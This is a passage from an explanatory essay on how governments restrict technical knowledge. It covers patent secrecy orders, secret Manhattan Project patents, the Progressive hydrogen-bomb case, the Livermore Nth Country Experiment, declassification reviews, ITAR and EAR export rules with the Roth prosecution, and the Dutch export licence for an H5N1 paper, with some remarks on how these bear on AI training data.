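The study is especially relevant to semi-public knowledge because the older patents stayed public. Anyone could read the 1980 antenna patent and try to improve it, yet hiding a single further step was apparently still enough to slow the work that followed.

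De Rassenfosse and colleagues found a statistically clear decline only among inventors more than 500 kilometres from the older patent's owner. They suggest that nearby inventors depend less on the published document because they share a knowledge base and work on similar problems. Some of them may have rediscovered the secret step and others may have heard about it, but citations can't distinguish the two. Citations also can't show how often two laboratories did the same research because neither knew of the other. The researchers mention this duplication as another drawback of secrecy but leave measuring it to other studies.

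A later change in the law offers a comparison because it increased disclosure instead of restricting it. In November 2000, the United States began publishing most patent applications without waiting for a patent to be granted. Twenty-six Nobel laureates had opposed the idea because they expected it to discourage invention. A research summary from CEPR, a European network of economists, reports that patenting and research spending rose instead.

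### How far the results apply today

Wartime inventors had unusually strong reasons to obey secrecy orders. Many supported the war, many sold to the government, and they could expect secrecy to end with the fighting, even if nobody knew when that would be. The later study suggests that most recipients keep quiet in peacetime too, but today's orders can be renewed indefinitely, which gives a small firm more reason not to apply for a patent.

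The wartime programme also caught most inventions before anyone had published a full description. Withholding that description sometimes hindered copying even when the product itself was in plain sight. The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) describes a copper-based paint that let wartime ships stay at sea for 18 months with almost no loss of speed, when previously they had needed to dock every six months. A Navy lawyer said he could hand anyone a barrel of the paint and defy them to copy it in any reasonable time, whereas a patent application was "a book which tells the complete story". Secrecy orders can still reach many new inventions before they are published, but most of the text in an AI model's training data has already been published.

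In the 1940s, an inventor who wanted to spread a design widely needed a journal or publisher willing to print it. Anyone can now post a design online in minutes, so a secrecy order on one person is likely to delay its spread for much less time.

The 41% figure therefore should not be applied to knowledge already circulating. Restricting such knowledge should do less harm to later inventors, because they can get it elsewhere, but for the same reason it should also do less to stop an adversary. The closest either study comes to testing this is the finding that secrecy had little measurable effect on inventors within 500 kilometres.

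## Nuclear weapons patents and the Progressive case

Most of the secrecy orders that survived the mass release of 1945 covered nuclear inventions. Besides restricting other people's patent applications in this field, the government secretly filed many of its own on the work of the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. Patenting a secret weapon was odd, since the threat of a lawsuit was unlikely to deter an enemy from building a bomb.

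### Secret applications for the atomic bomb

The practice grew out of a problem with two French patent applications. In 1939 a group at the Collège de France in Paris, including the physicists Frédéric Joliot and Hans von Halban, sought patents on what amounted to a nuclear reactor. It had already published its finding that uranium could sustain a chain reaction. The historian Alex Wellerstein tells the story in *This Week in Nuclear History*, on his blog Restricted Data. By March 1942 the applications were pending in the US patent office, and Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, was worried. Granting them would make the idea of a working reactor public and give the rights to foreigners, while contesting them would force the government to argue about atomic energy in the open. Bush followed the Commissioner of Patents' suggestion to use the secrecy law left over from the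 First World War.

The order kept the descriptions out of print in the United States but couldn't restrict what the French physicists knew. Joliot was in occupied Paris, and Halban had escaped to Britain, which granted both patents in 1948. In the United States, secrecy mostly delayed the dispute over ownership. An American court settled it in 1959, rejecting the French claims because the descriptions were not detailed enough to teach a skilled reader how to build a reactor. Wellerstein finds this a little unfair, since the judges were reading a 1939 text when real reactors already existed. He thinks the patent office would probably have granted the patents promptly in any other industry.

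In the summer of 1942 President Roosevelt directed officials to control the atomic bomb project through patents as far as they could, according to the official history by the Manhattan District (1946), the army organisation in charge. Officials feared that a private inventor or a foreign scientist would patent something essential first, and that the project's own scientists would use their patents to influence policy. Leo Szilard, a physicist with a claim to the first reactors, tried to use his that way. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, told him to sign over his rights or leave, according to Wellerstein's *The Secret Patents for the Atomic Bomb*. Szilard signed them over. Wellerstein told National Public Radio that the aim was "a patent monopoly on an entire brand new industry", in a story carried by WVIA, *The Rush to Patent the Atomic Bomb* (2008).

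By the end of 1946, the project's patent staff had logged about 5,600 inventions and approved some 2,100 applications for filing, but had not yet filed them all. They had gone through more than 8,500 technical reports and 6,300 notebooks to find the inventions.

Almost nobody could read the applications. The patent office stamped them secret and stored them in a vault without examining them. In early 1946 Captain Robert Lavender, the project's patent adviser, told a Senate committee that the patent on the bomb itself lay in a special safe there, according to *Atomic Bomb Secret*, a newspaper report in Papers Past. The patent staff, however, had to read very widely. Groves's project gave most workers only the facts they needed and disguised many of those with code words, whereas the applications explained everything in language that any engineer could follow. The government's own vault thus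 created a compilation problem, and some people regarded it as a major security risk after the war.

The secrecy orders could also have given outsiders clues about which subjects the government cared about, because anyone who applied for a patent on a related subject got a notice that the application was now secret. Some officials worried that a spy might file an application to see what happened, though apparently none did.

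Wellerstein estimates that the patent office has since granted at least 500 of the wartime patents. The project filed for one of them, on a chemical process, in September 1945, and it was granted in July 2004. The patent on the bomb itself was still secret in 2008. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Patent Collection* describes how staff scanned the laboratory's old patents for a classified digital library. In *Patenting the Bomb* (2008), Wellerstein judges that patents now look "inadequate, if not unnecessary" for controlling nuclear weapons. This seems right, because Congress soon passed a law that applied to the knowledge directly.

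### How Congress made nuclear knowledge secret

Patent Librarian's *Patenting the Atomic Bomb* (2008) explains that the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 prohibited patents on atomic weapons. The Act also created the category of Restricted Data, and a new Act in 1954 kept both measures. The patent ban applies to inventions that are useful only in atomic weapons, so lawyers could still patent a component by describing it more generally. Wellerstein gives the example of a switch from the first atomic bombs. Its patent, granted in 1967, describes it as suitable for any type of bomb and doesn't mention its original purpose.

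Of the two measures, Restricted Data matters more to people outside the government. Davida could have avoided a secrecy order by sending his cipher to a journal, but a physicist who worked out a bomb design at home could not avoid the Restricted Data rules that way. The 1954 Act forbids anyone to disclose Restricted Data "with reason to believe" that it will harm the United States or help a foreign nation. It also lets the government seek a court injunction before the disclosure happens.

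The same Act loosened some controls to encourage peaceful uses of atomic energy. In the mid-1950s, for example, the government issued many patents in quick succession on wartime machines for separating uranium. The government could therefore make nuclear knowledge public when it chose to. In 1979 a magazine, The Progressive, published nuclear information without the government's approval.

### The Progressive and the hydrogen bomb

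Howard Morland, a freelance writer on energy and nuclear weapons, wrote an article for *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, on how a hydrogen bomb, or thermonuclear weapon, works. Hydrogen bombs are much more powerful than the atomic bombs of 1945, and only five countries had them at the time. Morland and his editor, Erwin Knoll, wanted to show that secrecy did not protect the country and kept citizens out of an important debate. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, Morland said all his information came from unclassified sources.

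On February 27 the managing editor, Samuel Day, sent the article to the Department of Energy and asked it to check the technical accuracy. Officials decided that a significant portion was Restricted Data. They didn't object to the rest, and on March 2 they offered to help rewrite the secret passages so that the article could appear. The magazine refused. Its lawyer said on March 7 that it would publish unless a court stopped it, and the government sued the next day. These dates come from the findings of Robert Warren, a federal judge in Milwaukee, in Warren (1979), *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* He temporarily stopped publication on March 9 and heard the full argument on March 26.

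Day's request had put the department in an awkward position. Its officials normally avoid confirming anything about nuclear weapons, but they had to go to court to prevent publication, which revealed that Morland had got something important right.

The government conceded that some of the information was public but said that the article also contained a core that nobody had published. It argued separately that even public information could become secret if someone compiled it in a way that threatened immediate, direct and irreparable harm. The magazine replied that any diligent person could find the material and that other countries already had it or could get it.

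Both sides relied on Hans Bethe, a physicist who had helped build the first atomic bombs. An expert for the magazine cited an article Bethe had published on the hydrogen bomb. Bethe gave evidence for the government, saying that the public literature did not contain the design ideas in Morland's article.

Warren accepted the government's case. He found that the article contained concepts vital to the bomb that he could not find in public sources. He wrote that published material suggested several possible designs but did not correctly describe the American one. He added that assembling even the public parts had taken skill, because Morland had to recognise what was relevant, ask the right questions or make the right guesses. Warren compared this to the work of the physicist G. I. Taylor, who had calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. Most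 of the magazine's readers could not have done that calculation.

He thought that making a bomb took a large industry and many capable scientists, so the article would not let anyone make one at home. But he worried that it might help a medium-sized country that already had some of these to save time by avoiding dead ends. As an example, he cited the French physicists of the late 1930s, who overlooked a basic point about chain reactions, and said that no nuclear physicist noticed the mistake for about a year.

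Warren distinguished the case from that of the Pentagon Papers, which the Supreme Court had let newspapers print eight years earlier. He said that the Papers were history and that the government had shown little danger from them beyond embarrassment, and a specific statute applied in Morland's case. He relied most on what he called the "disparity of risk". Wrongly letting the magazine publish could lead to thermonuclear war, while wrongly stopping it would seriously infringe the freedom of the press but a later court could correct the mistake.

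The obvious weakness of this reasoning is that a terrible enough outcome will justify almost any restriction if the judge doesn't ask how much publication changes its likelihood. Warren had only the competing opinions of experts on that question. He could reasonably say that publication might save a country time, but he was much less able to say how much time or what the country would do with it.

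Warren seems to have had doubts of his own, because he made a last attempt to avoid ruling. The Federation of American Scientists had suggested an out-of-court settlement and warned that similar conflicts could arise over other technologies, such as recombinant DNA. Warren proposed that a panel of two weapons scientists, two people from the media and a senior lawyer negotiate over the disputed passages. He gave the parties until two o'clock that afternoon to agree. When they did not, he issued a preliminary injunction against the magazine. As far as he knew, it was the first of its kind in American history.

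The injunction bound the magazine, its staff and its agents, but other people could still look for the same information. Other newspapers published it within months. The government then dropped the case, and *The Progressive* ran the article in November 1979, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), the October 1 ruling of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, consists only of the word "DISMISSED".

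### What the case left undecided

A preliminary injunction lasts only until a court has heard the case in full, and the judge needs to find only that the government is likely to win. The government never had to prove its case at trial, and no higher court reviewed Warren's reasoning. Other judges may find his opinion useful, but it does not bind them.

The case therefore did not settle whether the First Amendment allows a court to stop a publisher from printing Restricted Data, or whether Congress can make information secret if a private person worked it out without access to secret documents. Warren held that the Act was clear enough to apply to a magazine article, but an appeals court might have disagreed. Since nobody prosecuted the publishers, no court decided whether the government could have punished them after publication.

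The case decided less about compilations of public facts than its reputation suggests. Warren was plainly sympathetic to the argument that such a compilation could be secret, but he also found that some of Morland's concepts were not public. He therefore didn't have to decide how he would treat an article made up entirely of public facts. A government that wanted to suppress an accurate compilation of that kind would still have no clear precedent.

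It is also unclear how much harm publication did. Warren wrote that only time could show whether the choice was as stark as the government claimed, and after the dismissal the court had no reason to examine the question.

### The Nth Country Experiment

The government already had some evidence about what outsiders could work out. In the spring of 1964, the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began a secret test of whether a few capable physicists could design an atomic bomb from open sources. Intelligence analysts were then asking which country, the "Nth country", would be next to acquire nuclear weapons. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that collects declassified documents, has published what the government has released about the experiment.

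The laboratory first chose two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. They could use published literature and unclassified help with computing, but had to avoid contact with secret information. A supervising committee communicated with them only in writing, because the laboratory worried that an expert might give something away through "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions".

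The laboratory expected the work to take a year. Dobson and Selden finished a draft of their report in December 1966 and were ready for a "hypothetical test" in April 1967, three years after they started. The laboratory judged the experiment a success. After their last briefing there, James Frank, a veteran weapons designer, told them that their bomb would have exploded with a force similar to the Hiroshima bomb's. It would have been too big for a missile but small enough for an aeroplane or a truck.

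The physicists were ignorant of weapons, but Frank placed them in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates, and he doubted that just any three physicists could have done the same. They had a weapons laboratory's library and computers, and they could read two decades of published research on explosives and nuclear physics. Unlike the first designers, they also knew from the start that a bomb was possible. Some accounts make the achievement sound easier than it was. *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, in Nautilus, says the laboratory chose the physicists for their ignorance of the subject.

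The task was also harder than necessary because the physicists chose the more difficult of the two known types of atomic bomb, partly because they found it more interesting. Two reviewers objected that a real government might prefer quick results. The physicists thought they could have finished the simpler type much sooner.

The experiment supports the *Progressive*'s general claim that capable outsiders can recover nuclear secrets. But Dobson and Selden worked on an atomic bomb, and they saw "no way to design a credible thermonuclear explosive without testing". That makes it easier to believe Warren's finding that a description of a working hydrogen bomb would have saved somebody time.

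The physicists also didn't know whether their design would work until someone with experience told them. A country that repeated the exercise would have had to trust its calculations or test a bomb. An expert's reply can therefore be valuable even when it contains no new facts. The same danger arises with chatbots, and some AI developers try to limit it with classifiers for nuclear questions.

Because nuclear weapon designs are classified from the moment they are created, the laboratory gave the physicists security clearances to cover whatever they might invent. The government still withholds most of their report, including the bibliography of published works. Anyone may read those works, but the bibliography would show which of many thousands of publications had helped. Even critics of classifying compilations sometimes think this kind of expert selection is worth protecting.

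### Skills that documents don't convey

Building a weapon takes much more than a design on paper. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi distinguish explicit knowledge, which people can write down and copy, from tacit knowledge, which nobody has put into words and perhaps nobody can. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes their definitions. A violin maker can write down the thickness of every piece of wood, for example, but an apprentice still has to learn from the maker how the wood should feel and sound while working it.

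MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that nuclear weapons depend heavily on tacit knowledge. Designers learn judgement from experienced colleagues who criticise their proposals, and the people who make the parts learn by making them. Documents can't replace all of this. Similarly, Frank told officials in a briefing on the Livermore experiment that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that most technical people would find understanding much harder to transfer.

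In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, the sociologists Mackenzie and Spinardi reject on this basis the common view that no one can uninvent nuclear weapons. They argue that if the world stopped designing and building them, people could lose the practical skills, and a country that wanted the weapons again would have to redevelop those skills even if it still had the documents.

The Livermore experiment counts against the stronger forms of this argument. Three novices produced a workable design without an experienced designer to teach them, under rules meant to exclude even hints from a colleague's facial expression. They could not have learned the laboratory's unwritten habits of judgement. But nobody built the device, though the report apparently had enough detail for a machine shop to do so, and practical problems are most likely to appear at that stage. The evidence fits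 a narrower claim, that tacit knowledge matters less for a basic design than for manufacture.

It is also only one of several obstacles. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, by Michael Dennis in a CIA journal, begins with a list of what a country needs, including nuclear material, processing plants, many kinds of specialists and a great deal of money. According to the Livermore report, the main expense was producing the plutonium, which typically cost $60 million for the facilities and about $10 million a year to run them, in the prices of the time.

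A lack of skills and materials would probably stop an individual who has a document but no laboratory, so restricting the document adds little. But a state with engineers and money, which is roughly the reader Warren had in mind, can acquire the skills by practice, and may save years if it knows which approach to practise.

### Taking released records back

The government tried to stop Morland's article, which was private work, before publication. In the late 1990s Congress turned to government records that officials had already released. Agencies were declassifying old files very quickly, and the Energy Department worried that they had released some nuclear information by mistake. There were also allegations of Chinese nuclear espionage. Congress responded in 1998 with the Kyl-Lott amendment.

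The current version of the law, *Protection Against Inadvertent Release of Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data* in the U.S. Code, requires agencies to check old records page by page before declassifying them, unless the records are "highly unlikely" to contain nuclear secrets. Formerly Restricted Data is still classified, despite its name. It mainly concerns the military use of nuclear weapons, such as the size of the stockpile and where the weapons were kept. The Energy Department also reviewed files that were already open to the public at the National Archives.

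Burr (2006), in *How Many and Where Were the Nukes?*, obtained the department's figures for the work from 1999 to August 2006:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Pages reviewed | More than 204 million |
| Pages withdrawn as Restricted Data | 2,314 |
| Pages withdrawn as Formerly Restricted Data | 4,326 |
| Total cost | $21.7 million |
| Cost for each page withdrawn | About $3,300 |

Reviewers thus withdrew about one page in 31,000. If the purpose was to recover weapon designs, which would be Restricted Data, the cost was more than $9,000 a page, and not all of those pages would have described designs. The rate varied a good deal between batches. *DOE Reports on Inadvertent Disclosures of Classified Info* (Aftergood, 2006) reports that reviewers identified 736 pages for withdrawal in a later group of about 465,000, or about one in 630.

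A page containing a useful design could be worth far more than $3,300. Burr accepts that recovering such pages made sense, though he wonders whether an adversary would have found them among so many others. He mainly objects that reviewers spent much of their effort on information that was no longer sensitive. Nearly two-thirds of the withdrawn pages were Formerly Restricted Data, and he suspects that many were about where the United States had kept nuclear weapons decades earlier.

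Paper files are about the easiest released information to take back, but even then an archivist can't recover a visitor's notes. Widely published facts are harder still to withdraw. In a separate review, Pentagon officials blacked out the numbers of American missiles in Cold War documents, although defence secretaries had announced those numbers at the time. Burr could fill in many of the gaps from the old public reports. The Pentagon restored one set of charts in September 2006 after his organisation appealed.

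Burr also describes a 1968 document that gathered the country's nuclear arrangements with its allies. Some military officials had objected to putting everything in one place, in case it leaked. The government released the document with the countries' names removed, but the sections seemed to be in alphabetical order. Burr used that order, the length of each section, and other public records to work out the probable identity of many of the countries.

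The checking also delayed the release of harmless records. *Declassification as Usual Mindset Responsible for the National Declassification Center's Languid Pace* (Unredacted, 2012) gives the example of Vietnam War-era applications to marry Vietnamese citizens. Officials had to certify that these were highly unlikely to contain nuclear secrets before the public could see them.

Withdrawing a document can draw attention to it. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Audit of the Withdrawal of Records from Public Access* (2006) warned of this after examining other withdrawals from the National Archives, which did not include the nuclear pages. In one case, the Central Intelligence Agency worried that readers would notice which records were missing, so it also withdrew a considerable number of unclassified records to hide which ones it was trying to protect.

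## Export rules for technical data and the Roth prosecution

Universities worry much more about export rules than secrecy orders. Many engineering departments depend on foreign graduate students, and showing controlled data to one of them can be a deemed export. In 2008 a jury in Knoxville, Tennessee, convicted a professor, John Reece Roth, of illegally exporting military research, mainly by letting his students see it.

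### Technical data, technology and deemed exports

The ITAR cover the military goods on the State Department's US Munitions List and the technical data needed to design, make, operate, repair, test or modify them. The definition of technical data in the Code of Federal Regulations excludes basic marketing descriptions and general principles commonly taught in schools and universities. A professor may therefore explain lift to anyone, even though military aircraft depend on it.

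The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) define "technology" as information necessary for activities such as developing, producing, using or repairing an item, according to *Technology Definitions*, a page from DTSA, the Pentagon office that helps review export licences. The information can be in a drawing, a formula or a conversation, or it can be something a visitor learns by looking at a machine.

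*Licenses for the Export of Technical Data and Classified Defense Articles*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires Americans to get a State Department licence before disclosing technical data to any foreign person by any means, unless an exemption applies. Permanent residents of the United States don't count as foreign. The Commerce Department's rules are less strict, and some controlled technology can be exported without a licence, depending on the item, the country, the recipient and the purpose.

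The two sets of rules also treat nationality differently. Suppose an engineer was once an Iranian citizen and is now only a Canadian one. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, showing controlled technology to her in the United States is a deemed export to Canada, her most recent country of citizenship. Under the ITAR, it is an export to both Canada and Iran, because every citizenship she has ever held counts.

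A deemed export under the EAR requires a "release", which means that a foreign person learns the technology by inspecting something or through a spoken or written exchange. There is no release if a visitor walks past a controlled machine without learning how to make it. This definition fits conversations and the exchange of documents, but it is less clear how it applies to a chatbot's answer or to a foreign user who logs in to a model.

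### When published information counts as public

The ITAR excludes information that the public can get through particular channels. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Public domain* lists bookshops, open subscriptions, libraries, patents, conferences in the United States and second-class mail, a postal category that the Postal Service renamed in 1996. University research can also qualify. The list doesn't mention the internet. Its only general entry covers public release "in any form", but only after the responsible government agency has approved the release.

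The EAR's exclusion for published information is much broader than the ITAR's. The *Published* section of the Code of Federal Regulations covers anything available to the public without restrictions on further distribution. The channels it lists, including public websites and conferences in any country, are only examples. Submitting a manuscript to a journal also counts if the author intends it to become public. Some encryption software and gun-making files are exceptions. Just Security notes that information can therefore be "published" under the EAR and still fail the ITAR test.

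Stony Brook University warns its researchers in *Regulatory Definitions of Publicly Available, Public Domain, and Published Overview* that even when either exclusion applies, a separate embargo may stop them from sending public information to a sanctioned country.

An author needs no permission to publish most unclassified technology covered by the EAR, because publication itself removes it from the rules. Whether the ITAR require permission is disputed. Their text requires approval for release "in any form" but does not mention approval for books or libraries. In June 2015 the State Department proposed a new definition of the public domain that would have settled the dispute in its own favour. The definition would have recognised websites as a way to make information public, but it would have excluded any technical data released without an authorised official's approval, regardless of who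 had paid for the research. A person who passed on such data knowing that its release had not been approved could have broken the law, even if the data were already on a public website.

The department said it was only making an existing requirement explicit, but that is hard to reconcile with its own record. In 1980 it told exporters that publishing data inside the United States did not need approval. In 1984, after Justice Department lawyers had warned about prior restraint, it removed a footnote that seemed to require approval. Export Law Blog, a lawyer's commentary, mocked the drafters for seeming to know little about the internet.

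The Commerce Department had proposed its own new definitions at the same time, and it adopted the present wording of "published" a year later in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016). The State Department finalized definitions of some shared terms, such as "export", but never adopted its new definition of "public domain". The paragraph meant for the approval rule was still blank in early 2026. The text of ITAR therefore doesn't clearly require permission to publish the data it covers, although the State Department has said that it does.

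### One engineering note in four places

Suppose an engineer in Michigan, working without a government contract, writes a two-page note on how to stop a driver's seat from rattling. This example treats the note as "technical data" if the seat belongs to an armoured vehicle on the Munitions List, and as "technology" if it belongs to a vehicle that the Commerce Department controls. The table shows how the rules apply to four things she might do with the note.

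| What she does | Technical data under the ITAR | Technology under the EAR |
|---|---|---|
| Sends it to an American in Texas | Not an export | Not an export |
| Shows it to a foreign student in Michigan | A deemed export that needs a licence or an exemption | A deemed export that may need a licence, depending on the student's country |
| Places it in a public library | Public domain on the text, though the State Department has argued that she needs approval first | Published, so no longer controlled |
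| Posts it on an open website | Probably still controlled unless an agency approved the release | Published, so no longer controlled |

*Activities that are not exports, reexports, retransfers, or temporary imports*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, exempts a transfer of technical data to an American inside the United States, but the recipient still can't forward the data to a foreigner. The ITAR also exempts some disclosures by a university to its foreign staff, but only to full-time regular employees who live in the United States and are not nationals of prohibited countries, so most students would not qualify.

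Oddly, putting a note on a library shelf in a small town may place it in the public domain, while posting it on a website that anyone in the world can read may not. On the literal text, the engineer could put the note in the library and then post it online, since it would already be in the public domain. This weakens a defense an official could offer, that the government needs to review website posts first because they spread information faster. It seems more likely that the drafters wrote their list before most people used the web.

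### Research that universities mean to publish

Universities avoid most of these difficulties through the exclusion for fundamental research. The exclusion grew out of a dispute in the early 1980s about how much the Soviet Union was learning from American campuses. In 1982 the Defense Department had about a hundred papers withdrawn from an optics conference in San Diego. Later that year, a National Academy of Sciences panel concluded that open scientific communication had contributed very little to Soviet gains.

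President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189 in September 1985. It defined fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly, as distinct from proprietary research and industrial development. Under the directive, these results should stay unrestricted as far as possible, and the government should classify federally funded fundamental research if national security requires controlling it. The directive made an exception for restrictions in existing statutes, so it did not override the Arms Export Control Act, which authorizes the ITAR. The Bush administration reaffirmed the directive in November 2001.

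Both sets of export rules now contain a version of this definition. The ITAR's version covers only accredited American universities, while the EAR's covers companies as well. Both require that the researchers be free to publish, though the EAR allow a short delay while a sponsor checks for patentable inventions or removes its own trade secrets. The EAR exempt only the results of the research, so a controlled design that a company lends to a laboratory for the work stays controlled.

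A university can lose the exclusion by agreeing to certain contract terms. The University of Tennessee at Chattanooga's *Export Exclusions* lists clauses that forfeit it, such as a ban on foreign staff or a sponsor's right to approve publications. A private side deal between a professor and a sponsor also forfeits it. A laboratory could therefore be barred from showing a Chinese student a measurement that another laboratory, under a different contract, could share.

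This has a practical advantage, though it may sound arbitrary. Scientists can read a contract before they sign it, even though they can't know in advance what an experiment will reveal, and an agency that expects sensitive results can insist on restrictions. But the exclusion offers no way to stop an open project that unexpectedly produces something dangerous.

### Roth's drone research

Roth taught electrical engineering at the University of Tennessee in Knoxville. He specialised in plasma, the ionised gas that glows in lightning and fluorescent lamps. In 1997 his student Daniel Sherman showed that a simple electrical device called a plasma actuator could control airflow. Roth and Sherman shared the patent with a NASA scientist.

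The Air Force hoped that actuators could replace the mechanical flaps on small drones. In April 2005 it awarded a contract of about $750,000 to Atmospheric Glow Technologies, a company Sherman had helped found, according to *Why the Professor Went to Prison* (Golden, 2012). Roth owned a few per cent of the company. He and the university received a subcontract worth $73,000 a year.

Roth knew about the export rules from the beginning. According to *Government's Trial Brief*, the prosecution's summary of its case by Dedrick, Theodore and Mackie, he wrote in an October 2004 project plan that the work would be subject to the rules, and he signed the subcontract directly below a clause on export-controlled data. He still wanted Xin Dai, a doctoral student from China, to work on the project. At first Dai worked in the university laboratory while an American student, Truman Bonds, handled the more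 sensitive tests at the company. In July 2005 Bonds began emailing Dai his weekly reports. That autumn the company installed an instrument in Roth's laboratory to measure the forces that actuators produced. Dai used it regularly, and an Iranian student, Sirous Nourgostar, received a detailed demonstration.

In May 2006, Dai was about to graduate, and Roth wanted Nourgostar to replace him. The company refused. When Roth complained to the university, he revealed to its export control officer, Robin Witherspoon, that a Chinese student had been working on the project for a year without a licence. She told him that the project was controlled and warned him about taking its data on his upcoming lecture trip to China.

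Roth took a printed weekly report to China, along with other controlled documents on his laptop and a thumb drive. He also carried a printout of Witherspoon's warning. While there, he asked Dai to email him a draft paper containing project data, and had it sent to a Chinese professor's account because his own was not working. American customs officers searched him when he came home.

In September 2008, the jury convicted Roth of 15 illegal exports, one count of conspiracy and one count of wire fraud. The wire fraud count was for depriving the university of his honest services. He received 48 months in prison and two years of supervised release, according to the Justice Department's *Retired University Professor Sentenced to Four Years in Prison*. Sherman, who had testified against him, received 14 months. The company pleaded guilty and went bankrupt. Roth entered prison in January 2012, at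 age 74 or 75, after the Supreme Court declined to hear his case.

### How public the research was

Roth maintained that this was academic research on a subject already in the public domain. He had a reasonable argument that the subject was public. Golden reports that at least half a dozen countries were studying plasma actuators and that Russian researchers had put one on a glider. The Munitions List didn't mention actuators by name.

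The prosecution, however, concerned particular documents. Anyone could read the principle of the actuator in a patent, but the weekly reports recorded how specific designs had performed in tests for a military drone. A secrecy order on a patent application can similarly cover unpublished details of a known idea. The project also did not fit the exclusion for fundamental research, because the government had paid for it under a contract that barred foreign nationals and controlled the data.

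Roth did not press this defence on appeal, so no appeals court ruled on it. He argued instead that the data were not military because the next round of tests would use a commercially available aircraft. Judge Boyce Martin, writing for a three-judge panel in *United States v. Roth* (2011), rejected this argument. He wrote that the definition of technical data includes information for design and development, so it applies at every stage of a project whose goal is a military drone. The court could decide whether the reports fitted the definition, but the statute forbids judges to review the government's decision to put an item on the Munitions List.

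It is also unclear how much harm the disclosures did. The trial judge said they could have damaged American security, according to Physics Today's *Arms export law breaker to get prison sentence* (2009), and the Air Force abandoned the project. In a 2011 report, the FBI conceded that nobody knew how China had used the information. The prosecution didn't have to show that anyone had used it. Nobody opened the files on the laptop and thumb drive while Roth was in China, but taking technical data out of the United States is an export even if nobody reads it. The ITAR now exempt some data that travel under strong encryption, but not data that someone deliberately stores in a prohibited country such as China.

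### What Roth had to know

The statute punishes only "willful" violations. Roth wanted the judge to tell the jury that the government had to prove he knew the items were on the Munitions List. The judge required the jury to find only that Roth intended to do something he knew was unlawful, and told it to acquit him if he had acted by mistake or in a good-faith belief that his conduct was lawful.

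Martin upheld that instruction. He relied on *Bryan v. United States* (1998), in which the Supreme Court had held that an unlicensed gun dealer need only know that his conduct was unlawful to be convicted. Tax offences require more knowledge because tax law is so complicated that an ordinary person may break it innocently. Martin reasoned that exporting weapons data was different from a tax offence because only educated people with unusual access to military technology could do it.

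This is convincing for someone who smuggles missile parts, but less so for a professor who emails a laboratory report to his own student, which looks innocent and which he may sincerely think is exempt as research. The repeated warnings Roth received are a stronger basis for his conviction. He testified at trial that he hadn't known using the two students broke his contract, according to Scientific American's *Tennessee physicist sentenced to 4 years for sharing drone plans*, but the contract and the emails made this hard to believe.

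Other courts have mostly agreed about what a defendant must know. Martin noted that one earlier Eighth Circuit decision seemed to require knowledge of the Munitions List. *Fourth Circuit Holds That Defendant Can Be Guilty of Criminal Violation* (Davis and McVey, 2014) describes a later case in which a State Department officer had tried to ship ammunition to Jordan. The court did not require him to know that the ammunition was listed.

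The prosecution may also have to prove that the material was not in the public domain. In *United States v. Mak* (2012), the Ninth Circuit upheld Chi Mak's conviction for conspiring to send export-controlled material to China. The court rejected his free-speech challenge to the law and approved jury instructions that required the government to prove his documents were not in the public domain.

A researcher who honestly but mistakenly believes that her data is in the public domain can therefore avoid prison, but she can still face civil penalties, which the government can impose for an export violation without proving that she knew she was breaking the rules.

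Many universities responded cautiously to Roth's conviction, and representatives of more than 75 attended government briefings on the case. The University of Notre Dame's air-flow research centre already turned away applicants from prohibited countries. Its director told Golden that getting approval for them, or keeping them on separate basic research, was "just too difficult". The rules allow universities to admit such students but require a licence before showing them controlled data. The State Department typically denies those licences for about 25 countries, so the rules can still keep students out in practice.

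### A Dutch export licence for a bird-flu paper

The European Union's export rules also exempted information in the public domain and "basic scientific research", meaning research done chiefly to learn about fundamental principles and not primarily directed at a specific practical aim. This research exemption depended on the purpose of the work, whereas the American exclusion depends mainly on whether researchers are free to publish.

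For some projects, it was easy to decide whether the exemption applied. An energy institute in Norway, which follows the European rules, tested nuclear fuel for the Brazilian navy's submarine programme and sent the results back electronically without a licence. King's College London's *Catalogue of Case Studies on Intangible Technology Transfers* (2020) concludes that the exemption could not apply, because a client had commissioned the tests for a particular use. The catalogue also describes 20 civil nuclear projects that British universities ran with Indian researchers. Officials decided that none of them needed export controls, although it was often hard to predict what the research would produce.

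The case of Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, was much harder. His team had studied whether the H5N1 bird-flu virus could become transmissible through the air between mammals, and he planned to publish the results in *Science*, an American journal. The Dutch government told him he needed an export licence to send the manuscript out of the European Union, because H5N1 was on the list of controlled viruses. Fouchier at first said he would publish without one, but he applied under protest in April 2012. The government granted the licence within days, and the paper appeared in June.

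An American scientist with the same unclassified paper would probably not have needed a licence, because the EAR exclude manuscripts that authors submit to journals for publication. The American government had used persuasion instead, through its biosecurity advisers, who asked Fouchier and another team to leave out some details. The advisers changed their minds in March 2012 after seeing revised manuscripts.

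Fouchier's employer went to court arguing that he had never needed the licence. In September 2013 a court in Haarlem ruled for the government. It read the exemptions narrowly because the rules were meant to prevent the spread of biological weapons, and it found that the research had a practical aim. Fouchier had also argued that his methods were already public, but the court answered that his team had made its own choices in using them and had produced something new, in effect treating expert work on public material as new information.

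The ruling on practical aims is harder to defend. A biologist who wants to know whether something is possible often has to try to do it, so most laboratory experiments have a practical aim in this sense. If such an aim defeats the exemption, then the exemption protects very little experimental biology. The government could reply that the court was concerned only with listed viruses, and that the exemption would still cover nearly all other research.

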